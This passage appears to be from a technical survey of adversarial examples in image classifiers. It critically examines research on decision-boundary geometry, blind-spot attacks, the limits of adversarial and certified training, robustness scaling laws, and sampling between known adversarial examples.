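A second theorem, which does not assume linearity, shows that there is a single line, perpendicular to the data, along which a long enough move changes the label of any given point with high probability. The distance needed grows with the output and with √(d/ℓ). The constants are too loose to give a useful figure for real images. In the CIFAR-10 example, the theorem applies only to networks with at most eight hidden units. If two of the eight are active and favour the other class, the guaranteed distance is about 47 times the output, while no two valid CIFAR-10 images are more than 55 apart.

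Starting with smaller weights, or adding a penalty that shrinks all weights during training, reduces the leftover gradient. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. Attacks perpendicular to the data subspace then needed larger changes, while attacks within it needed changes of about the same size as before. But real images don't lie exactly on a flat subspace, and extending the theorem to curved manifolds is still an open problem. Networks trained with a modest weight penalty also remain easy to fool, so leftover weights probably aren't the whole explanation.

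### A boundary that clings to the manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel propose that the boundary runs alongside the manifold of natural images instead of cutting across it. If we picture the manifold as a horizontal sheet, the boundary first moves close to the whole sheet, in a fast phase of training they call clinging. In a second, slower phase, it develops shallow dimples that pass below the images of one class and above those of the other. The dimples can stay shallow if the network's scores change steeply in the vertical direction, but that steepness also puts every image a short vertical step from the wrong class.

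The model offers an explanation for a puzzling experiment that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. They altered training images to fool one network, labeled each altered image with the class the network mistook it for, and trained a second network on these images alone. The second network still classified many ordinary images correctly. Suppose there are only two classes, and the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cat images and ε above the guacamole images. The attack moves cats down by 2ε and guacamole up by 2ε. The altered cats are then labeled "guacamole" and the altered guacamole "cat". To fit these labels, the second network's boundary can pass ε above the altered cats, which is ε below the original cats, exactly where the first boundary was. The same calculation works for guacamole. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the result to patterns that predict the class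 but that people don't notice. Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as compatible.

They could observe both phases in networks trained on data with one or two dimensions. On CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to a ResNet-50's decision boundary during training. The distance fell in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This fits the clinging phase, although the distance was already small before training. It is weaker evidence for dimples, because an average distance doesn't show the boundary's shape. The paper also leaves open why adversarial examples transfer between different models.

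### Are adversarial changes perpendicular to the manifold?

If the boundary runs alongside the manifold, the shortest path across the boundary should be almost perpendicular to the manifold. To test this, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold around each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then split adversarial changes into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The off-manifold part alone was almost enough to change the label, while the on-manifold part had little effect on the logits. Restricting PGD to off-manifold directions made the changes only slightly longer, while restricting it to on-manifold directions made them much longer.

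Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset with a known manifold by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image that these transformations could produce from the same letter and font. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved nearly straight away from the manifold. A cruder test on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, gave the same result.

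Both results are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost any direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. If the manifold has k of n dimensions, typically only a fraction √(k/n) of a random direction's length lies along it. The letter images have 784 pixels and six transformation parameters, so the fraction is 9%. Autoencoders typically use a tenth to a hundredth of the input dimensions, which gives between 32% and 10%. If the boundary is flat and the gradient points in a random direction, an off-manifold attack would need a change at most about 5% longer than an unrestricted attack, and an on-manifold attack would need one 3 to 10 times as long.

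The experiments are evidence against a boundary that crosses the manifold at a right angle, since the shortest path across such a boundary would lie on the manifold. But they can't distinguish a network that has developed steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold, as the dimpled manifold model requires, from one whose gradients are unrelated to the manifold. The on-manifold parts of the perturbations weren't purely random, though. In an attack that turned an 8 into a 2, the on-manifold part darkened the strokes that close the loops of the 8.

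### Errors on the manifold

Some adversarial examples lie on the manifold, so off-manifold directions can't explain all of them. Stutz and colleagues searched for on-manifold examples with generative models, which turn a short code into a realistic image. They changed the code, rather than the pixels, to raise the classifier's loss. Using a separate generative model for each class helped keep the true label the same. The attack made meaningful changes to the images, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

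When Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. On-manifold adversarial examples are therefore much like test errors that an attacker has deliberately searched for. The generative models only approximate real datasets, and the link between on-manifold attack success and test error was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated errors were less like real ones.

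An earlier experiment found adversarial examples on a manifold made of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a bound for this dataset that links the error rate to the average distance to the nearest error. In high dimensions, this distance is short even when errors are rare. If errors cover 1% of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the nearest one is on average no more than about 0.10 away, however the errors are arranged. In 20 dimensions, the limit is about 0.5. If natural images vary in only a few dozen ways, a small error rate doesn't force on-manifold errors to be close to every image.

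### The dimension of what a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues focus on the set of inputs that a network gives one class with a probability above 0.9, rather than on the manifold of natural images. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class, and they hypothesize that it extends in so many directions that every image lies close to it. If so, a network could become robust only if the dimension of this set fell to roughly that of natural images.

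The participation ratio was about 3,060 for the standard CIFAR-10 network. Across 18 networks of varying robustness, with each search again starting from random noise, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks. This is still far above the ratio of about 10 for natural images. The sets with lower ratios were also farther from the random starting images.

A toy model connects dimension with distance. If the set is a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

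(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term follows from the fact that two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by an amount with variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The ellipsoid can make up the difference in its own d directions, which leaves D − d. The second term is the extra distance when the ellipsoid is too short to reach far enough in those directions. For CIFAR-10, the first term is 510 when d is 10, 470 when d is 250 and only 2 when d is 3,060.

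The toy model doesn't bring the set close enough to explain adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues give a total squared distance of about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid, or a distance of 7.1. With the axis lengths they chose, their formula gives about 11, or a distance of 3.3. Both distances exceed 1.74, the largest L2 change that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. The model also measures distance from random noise rather than from photographs, where adversarial examples start.

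The set's strict dimension can't explain the differences between networks. The probability of a class changes continuously with the input, so the set has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not, just as adversarial regions do. The participation ratio is only a kind of effective dimension and doesn't measure volume, since a tiny ball and a huge one both have a ratio of 3,072. A high ratio therefore doesn't show that a network accepts exponentially more images than a person does.

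The comparison with people is also uneven, because for the human side Salvatore and colleagues measured only a collection of natural photographs. The set of all images that people accept as cats has full dimension too, since a person would still recognise a cat after a small change to any of the pixels.

### Does the measurement reflect the network or the noise?

A calculation supports the suspicion that the figure of 3,060 mostly reflects the starting noise. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the participation ratio depends on the number of samples. For N samples of pure noise in D dimensions, it is about DN/(D + N). With the million samples that Salvatore and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, noise alone would have a ratio of about 3,063. Their samples for standard networks had moved only a short way from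 the noise and still looked like it. If each search had started from an image of one uniform colour, the starting images would have had a ratio of at most 3, and samples that moved as little might have had a very low ratio too.

None of their controls settles this. They repeated the searches from natural images, the right starting point for this question, but reported only the distances, which were slightly shorter than those from noise and closely correlated with them. They also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a string of meaningless letters. The samples had about the same dimension as those for real descriptions, as one would expect if much of the dimension came from the noise. Finally, they varied the number of samples, which shows whether the estimate has levelled off but not whether it depends on the starting images.

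The starting noise could also produce part of the correlation across the 18 networks. Suppose every search adds a random change confined to the same ten directions. If the change has a typical length of 1, the samples have a participation ratio of about 3,058, nearly that of the noise. If the typical length is 16, the ratio is about 40. (Both figures ignore the limits on pixel values.) Searches on robust networks have to move farther to reach a high probability, so the ratio would fall with robustness even if the accepted sets had similar shapes.

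The evidence is stronger for the most robust networks, because their samples moved well away from the noise. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and these classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. But in a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratio for frog was still 3,016, so a network can be considerably robust and still have a very high ratio. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the ratio. Adversarial training may reduce the ratio and raise robust accuracy without one causing the other, and only an experiment that changes the ratio directly could test this.

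## What are blind regions, and why do they weaken defences?

A blind region is a part of input space with very little training data, so training does little to determine the model's answers there. Most of the space off the data manifold consists of blind regions. A finite training set also leaves gaps on the manifold, among images that people would easily recognise.

Research on adversarial examples describes three kinds of place as blind or hidden:

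- natural-looking inputs that differ from those in the training set
- inputs that random testing almost never reaches
- inputs far from any natural image to which the model still gives a definite class.

Random testing can miss inputs that lie right beside a training image. Adversarial training may cover such inputs well, so an input that random testing misses is not necessarily in a blind region.

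### Distance from the training images

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, investigated whether adversarial training gives less protection to images that are unlike the training images. Distance between pixels is a poor measure of likeness, so they compared images by their features, the list of numbers h(x) that a late layer of a network computes for an image x. They defined the distance from x to the training set as

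D(x) = (‖h(x) − h(x₁)‖ + … + ‖h(x) − h(x_k)‖) / k,

where x₁ to x_k are the k training images whose features are closest to those of x. In the main experiments k was 5.

They then attacked adversarially trained networks with an L-infinity version of C&W, using only test images that the networks classified correctly. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, the attack succeeded more often on images further from the training set. The trend was similar whether the features came from a standard or an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, it also held when k was 10, 100 or 1,000.

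This correlation doesn't prove that poor coverage causes the weakness. An image may have unusual features because it is ambiguous, and the network may then score the correct class only slightly above another. Such an image would be easy to attack no matter how many training images surrounded it.

### The blind-spot attack

Zhang and colleagues next moved images away from the training data on purpose. With pixel values running from −0.5 to 0.5, they replaced each test image x by

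x′ = αx + β.

An α below 1 lowers the contrast, and a β above 0 brightens the whole image. The new image, x′, is still easy to recognise and the network still classifies it correctly, so it is not itself an adversarial example. The blind-spot attack then searches for one close to x′.

A change of a given size does more damage when contrast is lower, so Zhang and colleagues also reported results with the budget multiplied by α. The table shows these results for an adversarially trained MNIST network. The fifth column is calculated from α, β and the budget, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

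| α | β | Accuracy before the attack | Budget | Brightest value the attack can give a black pixel | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.5% |
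| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

On Fashion-MNIST, setting α to 0.9 and β to 0.05 raised the attack's success rate from 6.4% to 56.0%, while accuracy before the attack stayed at about 86%.

During adversarial training with a budget of 0.3, a black pixel never became brighter than 0.3, so the network could become robust by treating every value up to 0.3 as black. Scaling and shifting brighten the black background before the attack begins, so the attack can then push it past 0.3. The success rate rises with the fifth column throughout the table, even when the results for an unscaled budget of 0.3 are added. The attack may therefore succeed more because the backgrounds are brighter than any in training than because of a general effect of distance.

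The scaled images were hardly any further from the training set in feature space than the originals. Zhang and colleagues present this as a reason defenders can't detect the attack reliably, but it also means feature distance can't explain why robustness collapsed.

Training on images with varied brightness would probably close this gap. Zhang and colleagues accept that such data augmentation may remove some blind spots, but argue that nobody can list every variation of high-dimensional images in advance. They estimate that about half of CIFAR-10's test images already lie in blind spots. To get that figure, they seem to count every image on which adversarial training fails, and so to assume that poor coverage is the cause.

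### Why a defence may not extend to new inputs

Adversarial training looks for network weights that minimise

(1/N) · Σᵢ max L(xᵢ + r, yᵢ),

where the maximum is over all changes r within the budget, and the sum runs over the N training images xᵢ with their labels yᵢ. Even a perfect solution would only control the network's answers within the budget of a training image. Few test images are that close to one, so their robustness depends on how well the network generalises.

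A network's accuracy can generalise to new images even when its robustness doesn't, because robustness requires the correct label throughout the ball around each image, not only at the image itself. In the MNIST experiment, accuracy stayed at about 98% while attack success rose from 9.7% to 99.95%. Measuring robust accuracy on the standard test set wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because those images have the same black backgrounds as the training images.

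Certified defences have a similar limit. They train a network so that a mathematical procedure can prove limits on the harm an attack can do. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them, one by Wong and Kolter and one by Sinha and colleagues, with an α of 0.9, a β of 0.05 and a budget scaled to match:

| Defence | Dataset | Attack success on original images | Attack success on scaled and shifted images |
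|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | MNIST | 2.2% | 80.7% |
| Wong and Kolter | Fashion-MNIST | 6.9% | 65.2% |
| Sinha and colleagues | MNIST | 12.2% | 45.6% |
| Sinha and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 31.4% | 62.9% |

Accuracy before the attack changed by less than one percentage point in all four cases. (The budget was 0.1 in L-infinity for the first defence and 2 in L2 for the second, so the rows don't show which is stronger.)

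These attacks are consistent with the proofs, because no change within the budget can alter the label of an image the procedure has certified. But training makes certificates easier to obtain around the training images and may leave the network fragile around others. A user who needs a guarantee for a new image has to run the procedure on that image.

### Cells without training images

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region*, measured coverage without using distances. They looked at which units in a network's last hidden layer receive positive input and which receive negative input. Images with the same pattern belong to the same cell of the input space. Park and colleagues call these cells decision regions, although a single class usually covers many of them. The populated region set consists of the cells that contain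 at least one training image.

Two networks of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes, had similar test accuracy but very different numbers of populated cells. In one, the number of populated cells was 99% of the number of training images, so nearly every image had a cell to itself. In the other it was 0.7%, or about 350 cells for 50,000 images. The network with fewer populated cells was more robust to FGSM and three multi-step attacks. Across 947 networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, those with fewer populated cells had higher robust accuracy in most cases.

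Park and colleagues compared 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images from populated cells with 1,000 from outside them. The images from outside were easier to attack with all four methods. This agrees with the link Zhang and colleagues found between distance and attack success, and extends it to networks without adversarial training.

An unpopulated cell can still be close to the training data. A layer with 256 units has 2^256 possible patterns, and an image moves to another cell as soon as one unit changes sign. When nearly every training image has its own cell, a test image can fall in an unpopulated cell and still be very similar to a training image. The four attacks also rely on gradients, so gradient masking could account for part of the difference in robustness.

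### Errors that random testing misses

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how often random testing misses errors close to an image. They trained small networks to separate pairs of classes and also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks. For each correctly classified image, they moved the image in a straight line along the gradient of the loss until the predicted label changed. They then tried 2,000 random changes to the original image, drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the length of the successful change.

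| Test images | Fooled by the gradient attack | Of these, fooled by any random change up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

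The first three rows are medians over several pairs of classes. An image counts as fooled if at least one of the 2,000 random changes alters its label, so the chance that a single random change works is much lower than the percentages shown.

The theory starts from a flat boundary at distance d from an image. If a random point is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R around the image, the probability that it lies across the boundary is at most

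½ · (1 − d²/R²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of input values. To see why, let p be the point on the boundary nearest to the image. By Pythagoras, every point of the ball beyond the boundary is within √(R² − d²) of p. The part of the ball beyond the boundary therefore fits inside half of a smaller ball with that radius. The volume of a ball is proportional to the nth power of its radius, which gives the bound.

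When the ball's radius is ten times the distance to the boundary, the bound implies that at least one of the 2,000 random changes should succeed for at most 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images. In the experiment, at least one succeeded for 40.6%. The gradient attack may have overestimated the distance, since it follows only one line. If the boundary were flat and 40% closer than the attack's estimate, at least one of 2,000 random changes would more likely than not cross it. Curved boundaries could also contribute to the discrepancy. The theory explains why random changes do much worse than chosen ones, but its exact probabilities are not accurate for these networks.

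Sutton and colleagues also show that the gap between the data and the boundary is what hides the problem. If the distance to the boundary stays the same as n grows, random changes of fixed length stop finding errors. But suppose that two classes fill the two halves of a ball and touch along the flat face between them. In high dimensions, nearly all the data then lie so close to that face that random changes keep finding errors, however large n becomes. (The argument concerns the total length of the change. Noise of fixed size per pixel gets longer as n grows, so its effect on the distance to a flat boundary doesn't shrink.)

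Adding random noise during training greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 without making the networks much harder to attack. Sutton and colleagues conclude that defences based on random noise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with n. This applies to defences that use noise to search for errors near an image. Randomized smoothing doesn't need this search, because it certifies the majority vote over noisy copies of the image instead of the original classifier.

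### Definite answers far from any photograph

Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, reversed the usual attack. They looked for an image that differs greatly from a photograph but gets the same label from the network. Their simplest method repeats the step

x_new = x − a · sign(∇L),

where a is a small step size and L is the loss for the correct class. Unlike FGSM, the method subtracts the sign of the gradient, which keeps the loss low while the image moves further and further from the original.

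They started from 1,000 ImageNet photographs and attacked four standard networks with four versions of this method. In the main comparison, the attacked network still gave the original class to between 43.5% and 94.4% of the altered images, while the other three networks did so for fewer than 4%. The location of a network's class regions far from natural images therefore seems largely specific to that network, whereas errors close to natural images often transfer between networks.

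Nie and colleagues describe the altered images as hard or impossible for people to recognise, but report no test with human viewers. They give the size of the change as 10,000, with pixel values from 0 to 255. If this is an L2 length spread evenly over 150,000 values, it averages about 26 brightness levels per value, and people can usually recognise a photograph under random noise of that strength. Either the stated size isn't a plain L2 length, or many of the images may be more recognisable than they say.

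These inputs lie in blind regions, since no training image resembles them. But calling them adversarial examples stretches the usual meaning of the term, because they aren't close to the original image. They also have no clear correct answer, because an image that looks like noise belongs to none of the 1,000 classes, yet an ordinary classifier has to choose one.

For the same reason, contracting the decision boundary around the data, as Nie and colleagues recommend, isn't enough by itself. Decision regions fill the whole input space, so shrinking the region for "dog" only moves the noise into another class's region. The model would need a way to reject inputs or express low confidence. Adversarial training near photographs doesn't directly teach this, although the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied classified a less varied set of inputs with high confidence.

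### Has more training data narrowed the gap?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares its entries with the best classifiers trained without regard to attacks. The top results are:

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered images | Best standard model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
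| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Adversarial training of very large models on web-scale image collections has also set ImageNet records, so results outside the leaderboard may exceed 62.12%.

More training data has helped. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues attacked in 2019 was already known to fall below 50% accuracy under a simple PGD attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% under AutoAttack, up from a previous record of 71%. They trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's own training set. They also used a large model and more computation,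 so not all of the gain is due to the data.

To separate these factors, they trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. In simplified notation, it is

loss = A/N^a + B(1 + q)^t / D^b + E(1 + q)^s,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and q measures how much the synthetic images differ statistically from real ones. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Adding more images shrinks only the middle term. With unlimited parameters and images, the loss would still be E(1 + q)^s, so the quality of the synthetic images affects the best result that any amount of them can achieve.

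The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10^21 for the 74% model. This is a very long extrapolation, and better training methods could change it.

Some of the remaining errors occur because the attack changed an image so that its original label no longer fits, rather than because of blind regions. In a small study with human viewers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this was true of about 10% of the attacked images. If that estimate is right, the gap left to close on CIFAR-10 is closer to 15 percentage points than 25.

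Higher robust accuracy also doesn't measure how much of the input space a defence covers. The leaderboard's attacks start from standard test images, which resemble the training images in brightness, contrast and much else. Synthetic images made to imitate CIFAR-10 may fill many gaps between its photographs but still omit the kinds of image that CIFAR-10 omits. Finding the remaining gaps would take attacks that start from deliberately altered images, as the blind-spot attack does.

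## Does sampling between known adversarial examples give new ones?

Once an attack has found several adversarial examples for one image, sampling the space between them is the way to look for more that takes the least compute. With a linear classifier, if two examples are assigned to the same wrong class, every point on the straight line between them is too. The margin by which that class outscores any other class at a point on the line is a weighted average of the margins at the two ends, so it is also positive.

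Mixing the examples pixel by pixel is riskier, because the classifier may get the result right. Suppose a classifier of two-pixel images is wrong exactly when the pixel values add up to more than 1. It is wrong at (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), but taking the lower value for each pixel gives (0.2, 0.2), where it is right.

### A box built from a hundred attacks

In 2022, Shu and colleagues tested pixel-by-pixel mixing on small image classifiers. Their method uses many adversarial examples of one clean image, all made with the same attack and all given the same wrong label:

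1. Collect at least 80 to 100 such examples.
2. For each pixel that the attack changed, find the lowest and highest value among the examples.
3. Keep the pixels with the widest ranges, and stop when the remaining ranges are so narrow that those pixels are nearly constant.
4. Draw 1,000 images from the box that these ranges define, and count how many the network gets wrong.

Pixels outside the box go back to their values in the clean image. The need for so many examples ruled out DeepFool and L-BFGS, as well as PGD on MNIST.

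In the main experiment, Shu and colleagues attacked a LeNet, a small convolutional network, on one MNIST test image of a 1. They trained nine more networks of the same design from different random starting weights and tested them on the same boxes. The momentum iterative attack and the basic iterative method (BIM) in the table are multi-step relatives of FGSM. The pointwise attack is designed to change as few pixels as possible, and NewtonFool follows the gradient to lower the probability of the correct class.

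| Attack and wrong label | Pixels changed by the attack | Pixels in the box | Errors of the attacked network | Errors of the nine other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum iterative, 0 | 462 | 230 | 99.6% | 100% for two, 23.5% for one, 0% for six |
| FGSM, 2 | 403 | 375 | 91.5% | 0% for all |
| Pointwise, 8 | 40 | 35 | 80.9% | 48% to 97.4% |
| BIM (L-infinity), 7 | 491 | 380 | 78.2% | 0% for all |
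| C&W, 6 | 318 | 150 | 0% | 65% to 100% for five, under 10% for four |
| NewtonFool, 2 | 403 | 60 | 0% | 58% to 100% for five, under 1% for four |

Sampling therefore gave many new adversarial examples in four boxes and none in the other two. *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Response Surface and Uncertainty Regions* (Shu, Xi and Kamhoua, 2021), an earlier version of the work, gives results for 29 boxes around the same digit. The attacked network misclassified more than half of the samples in 21 of these boxes and fewer than 5% in four others.

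### Why some boxes contain no errors

The method keeps the pixels on which the adversarial examples differ most and resets those on which they agree. But a pixel that every example changes by the same amount may be essential to the attack. NewtonFool changed 403 pixels and the box kept only 60 of them, so the samples lack most of the pixel changes that fooled the network. The box may contain none of the examples used to build it.

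How much this matters depends on how far past the boundary the attack stops. Standard C&W stops at the boundary, so undoing even a small part of the change can restore the correct label. The 2021 version by Shu and colleagues includes nine C&W boxes, one for each wrong label, that can be used to check this explanation. The middle column below shows the samples' average reported distance from the clean image, divided by that of the original adversarial examples.

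| Wrong label | Distance of samples relative to original examples | Errors of the attacked network |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 81% | 0% |
| 0 | 90% | 0% |
| 5 | 94% | 4.7% |
| 9 | 96% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | 84.7% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 105% | 85.5% |

In every box that kept at least 95% of the distance, most samples fooled the network, and every box that kept less failed. The 0% for C&W in the 2022 paper comes from the box that lost the most distance, so it is not typical of the attack.

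Samples from the momentum iterative box kept only 56% of the distance, and 99.6% of them still fooled the network. That attack usually goes well past the boundary, which leaves room to undo part of the change. Shu and colleagues report that adding more pixels to C&W and FGSM boxes eventually brought the attacked network's error rate close to 100%, as this explanation predicts.

A high error rate among 1,000 samples doesn't guarantee that the rest of a box is adversarial. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) also fits a box around attack results, but uses it only to limit the search for a smaller region that is guaranteed to be adversarial.

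### How far from the image, and how far from each other?

Shu and colleagues say their samples lie in a small neighbourhood of the clean image and give L2 distances to support this, but the figures can't be ordinary L2 distances. Changing 40 pixels by at most 1 each gives an L2 distance of at most √40, or 6.3, but the largest distance reported for the pointwise attack is 26.5. Two valid MNIST images can be at most 28 apart, yet the reported averages go up to 43.3. For CIFAR-10, the limit is 55.4 and the averages go up to 256.

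The numbers fit squared distances. When a black or white pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1, its squared change averages 1/3, so 35 such pixels would give an average squared distance of about 11.7. The reported average for the 35-pixel box is 10.0, and a few grey pixels could explain the difference.

If the distances are squared L2 distances, the momentum iterative samples are about 4.7 from the digit in L2, the NewtonFool samples are about 2.3 from it, and the CIFAR-10 samples are about 8.1 from their photograph. The last distance is not small, since Paiton and colleagues found errors on a standard CIFAR-10 network by moving only 0.5 in each of ten perpendicular directions.

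Shu and colleagues draw a neighbourhood of radius 6 around the digit, which on this reading is a radius of about 2.4. Of the six boxes in the 2022 paper, only the NewtonFool box lies entirely inside this neighbourhood, and the attacked network classified every sample from that box correctly. The evidence for errors inside the neighbourhood comes from the 2021 version, which has five more boxes there, with error rates between 39% and 93%.

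The samples may also differ very little from one another. If a box has 230 pixels, each with a range of 0.03, two random samples are typically only 0.19 apart, compared with 4.7 from each sample to the clean digit. In a linear classifier whose weights all have size 0.01, the standard deviation of the score across this box is 0.0013, while shifting all 230 pixels by 0.2 in the most harmful directions changes the score by 0.46. The true spread in the momentum iterative box is larger, because its narrowest range was 0.032 and some of the others were wider.

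Unless the centre of such a box lies almost exactly on the boundary, nearly all the samples get the same label as the centre, so testing 1,000 of them adds little to testing one. The shared label would explain why so many of the error rates are close to 0% or 100%.

The pointwise box is different because each of its 35 pixels can take any value from black to white. Two samples from it are typically about 2.4 apart, and the networks misclassify 80.9% of them. This is the best evidence in the 2022 paper that sampling can give adversarial examples that differ substantially. But Shu and colleagues don't report which wrong labels the networks give, so it isn't clear whether the samples reveal more than one kind of failure.

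### Many and rare at the same time

A set of adversarial examples can be enormous and still be almost impossible to find by chance. The NewtonFool box, for example, gives a range for each of 60 pixels, and the narrowest range is 0.03 wide. If all 60 ranges had that width, the box would fill 0.03^60, or about 10^−91, of the space of those pixels. It would still contain about 8^60, or 10^54, different images, because a range of 0.03 covers about eight brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

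The attacked network labels these samples correctly, but two of the retrained networks mislabel all 1,000. If a network mislabeled fewer than 99.7% of the images in the box, it would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 1,000 samples wrong. So nearly all of the 10^54 images in the box are probably adversarial examples for both networks.

However, a tiny volume doesn't distinguish errors from correct answers, because almost any set of images that resemble one particular image has a tiny volume. By the standard formula for the volume of a ball, the whole neighbourhood of radius 2.4 around an MNIST image fills only about 10^−348 of the 784-dimensional space.

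Because the errors are so rare, they are hard to find without an attack. *zoNNscan* (Jaouen and Le Merrer, 2018) instead samples points in a ball around an input and uses the network's confidence to calculate how strongly other classes are present there. This requires no known adversarial examples, but in thousands of dimensions random points can easily miss a boundary that a chosen change would cross. Box sampling avoids this problem because it samples where an attack has already found adversarial examples. It therefore can't find failures that the attack misses, a limitation that Shu and colleagues acknowledge.

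### Networks that disagree

Shu and colleagues define an uncertainty region as a connected set of inputs on which at least two networks disagree, although the networks have the same design and training data and differ only in their random starting weights. They sort the boxes into three types:

- The attacked network gets most samples wrong, but at least one other network gets them right. The FGSM and BIM boxes belong here.
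- The attacked network is right, but at least one other network gets most samples wrong, as with the C&W and NewtonFool boxes.
- Every network gets a large share of the samples wrong, as with the pointwise box. Shu and colleagues call this a transferable adversarial region.

The first two types are uncertainty regions.

Samples from a box can transfer to other networks better or worse than the examples used to build it. The original C&W examples with the label 6 fooled none of the other nine networks, but samples from their box fooled five of them most of the time. The original momentum iterative examples fooled each of the other networks at least 62% of the time, but samples from their box never fooled six of them.

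Two smaller experiments gave similar results. The first used five fully connected MNIST networks with three layers of 512 units. A C&W box of 230 pixels around a 5 fooled the attacked network on 94% of samples and the other four on none. A 440-pixel box around a 7 fooled the attacked network on 82% of samples and one other network on 78%.

The second experiment tested five MobileNets, which are compact convolutional networks, on a CIFAR-10 photograph of an aeroplane. BIM had changed nearly all of the photograph's 3,072 values to make the attacked network label it "deer". Shu and colleagues enlarged the box step by step to 2,000 values. Once the box reached about 200 values, the attacked network got every sample wrong, while one of the other networks got every sample right at every size. The error rates of two more networks rose at first and then fell.

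They present these results as evidence against universal transfer, but the earlier papers they cite had reported transfer rates that were often far below 100%, such as the 5.9% in the first experiment of Szegedy and colleagues.

The ten LeNets may also differ in more than their starting weights. Their error rates on ordinary test images fall almost steadily, from 3.3% and 3.5% for the first two networks to 1.2% for the last three. Longer training would explain this pattern better than different random starting weights, unless Shu and colleagues numbered the networks roughly by accuracy.

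In nine of the 29 boxes in the 2021 version, the error rates of all ten networks are within 6.5 percentage points of each other. In one box, for example, they all lie between 40.6% and 46.1%. Chance alone would produce about that much variation if every network had the same underlying error rate. This is strange because separately trained networks have different boundaries, so a narrow box should give them different rates, often near 0% or 100%. Perhaps the samples fell into two groups, one that fools every network and one that fools none, but points spread evenly through a box wouldn't normally do so. These nine boxes make up most of the evidence for transferable regions, and Shu and colleagues don't explain the pattern.

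The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes work in which adversarial examples from regions with sparse training data were more likely to transfer between models trained on the same data. One might expect the models to disagree most in those regions, because few training examples constrain their outputs there.

### Disagreement as an alarm

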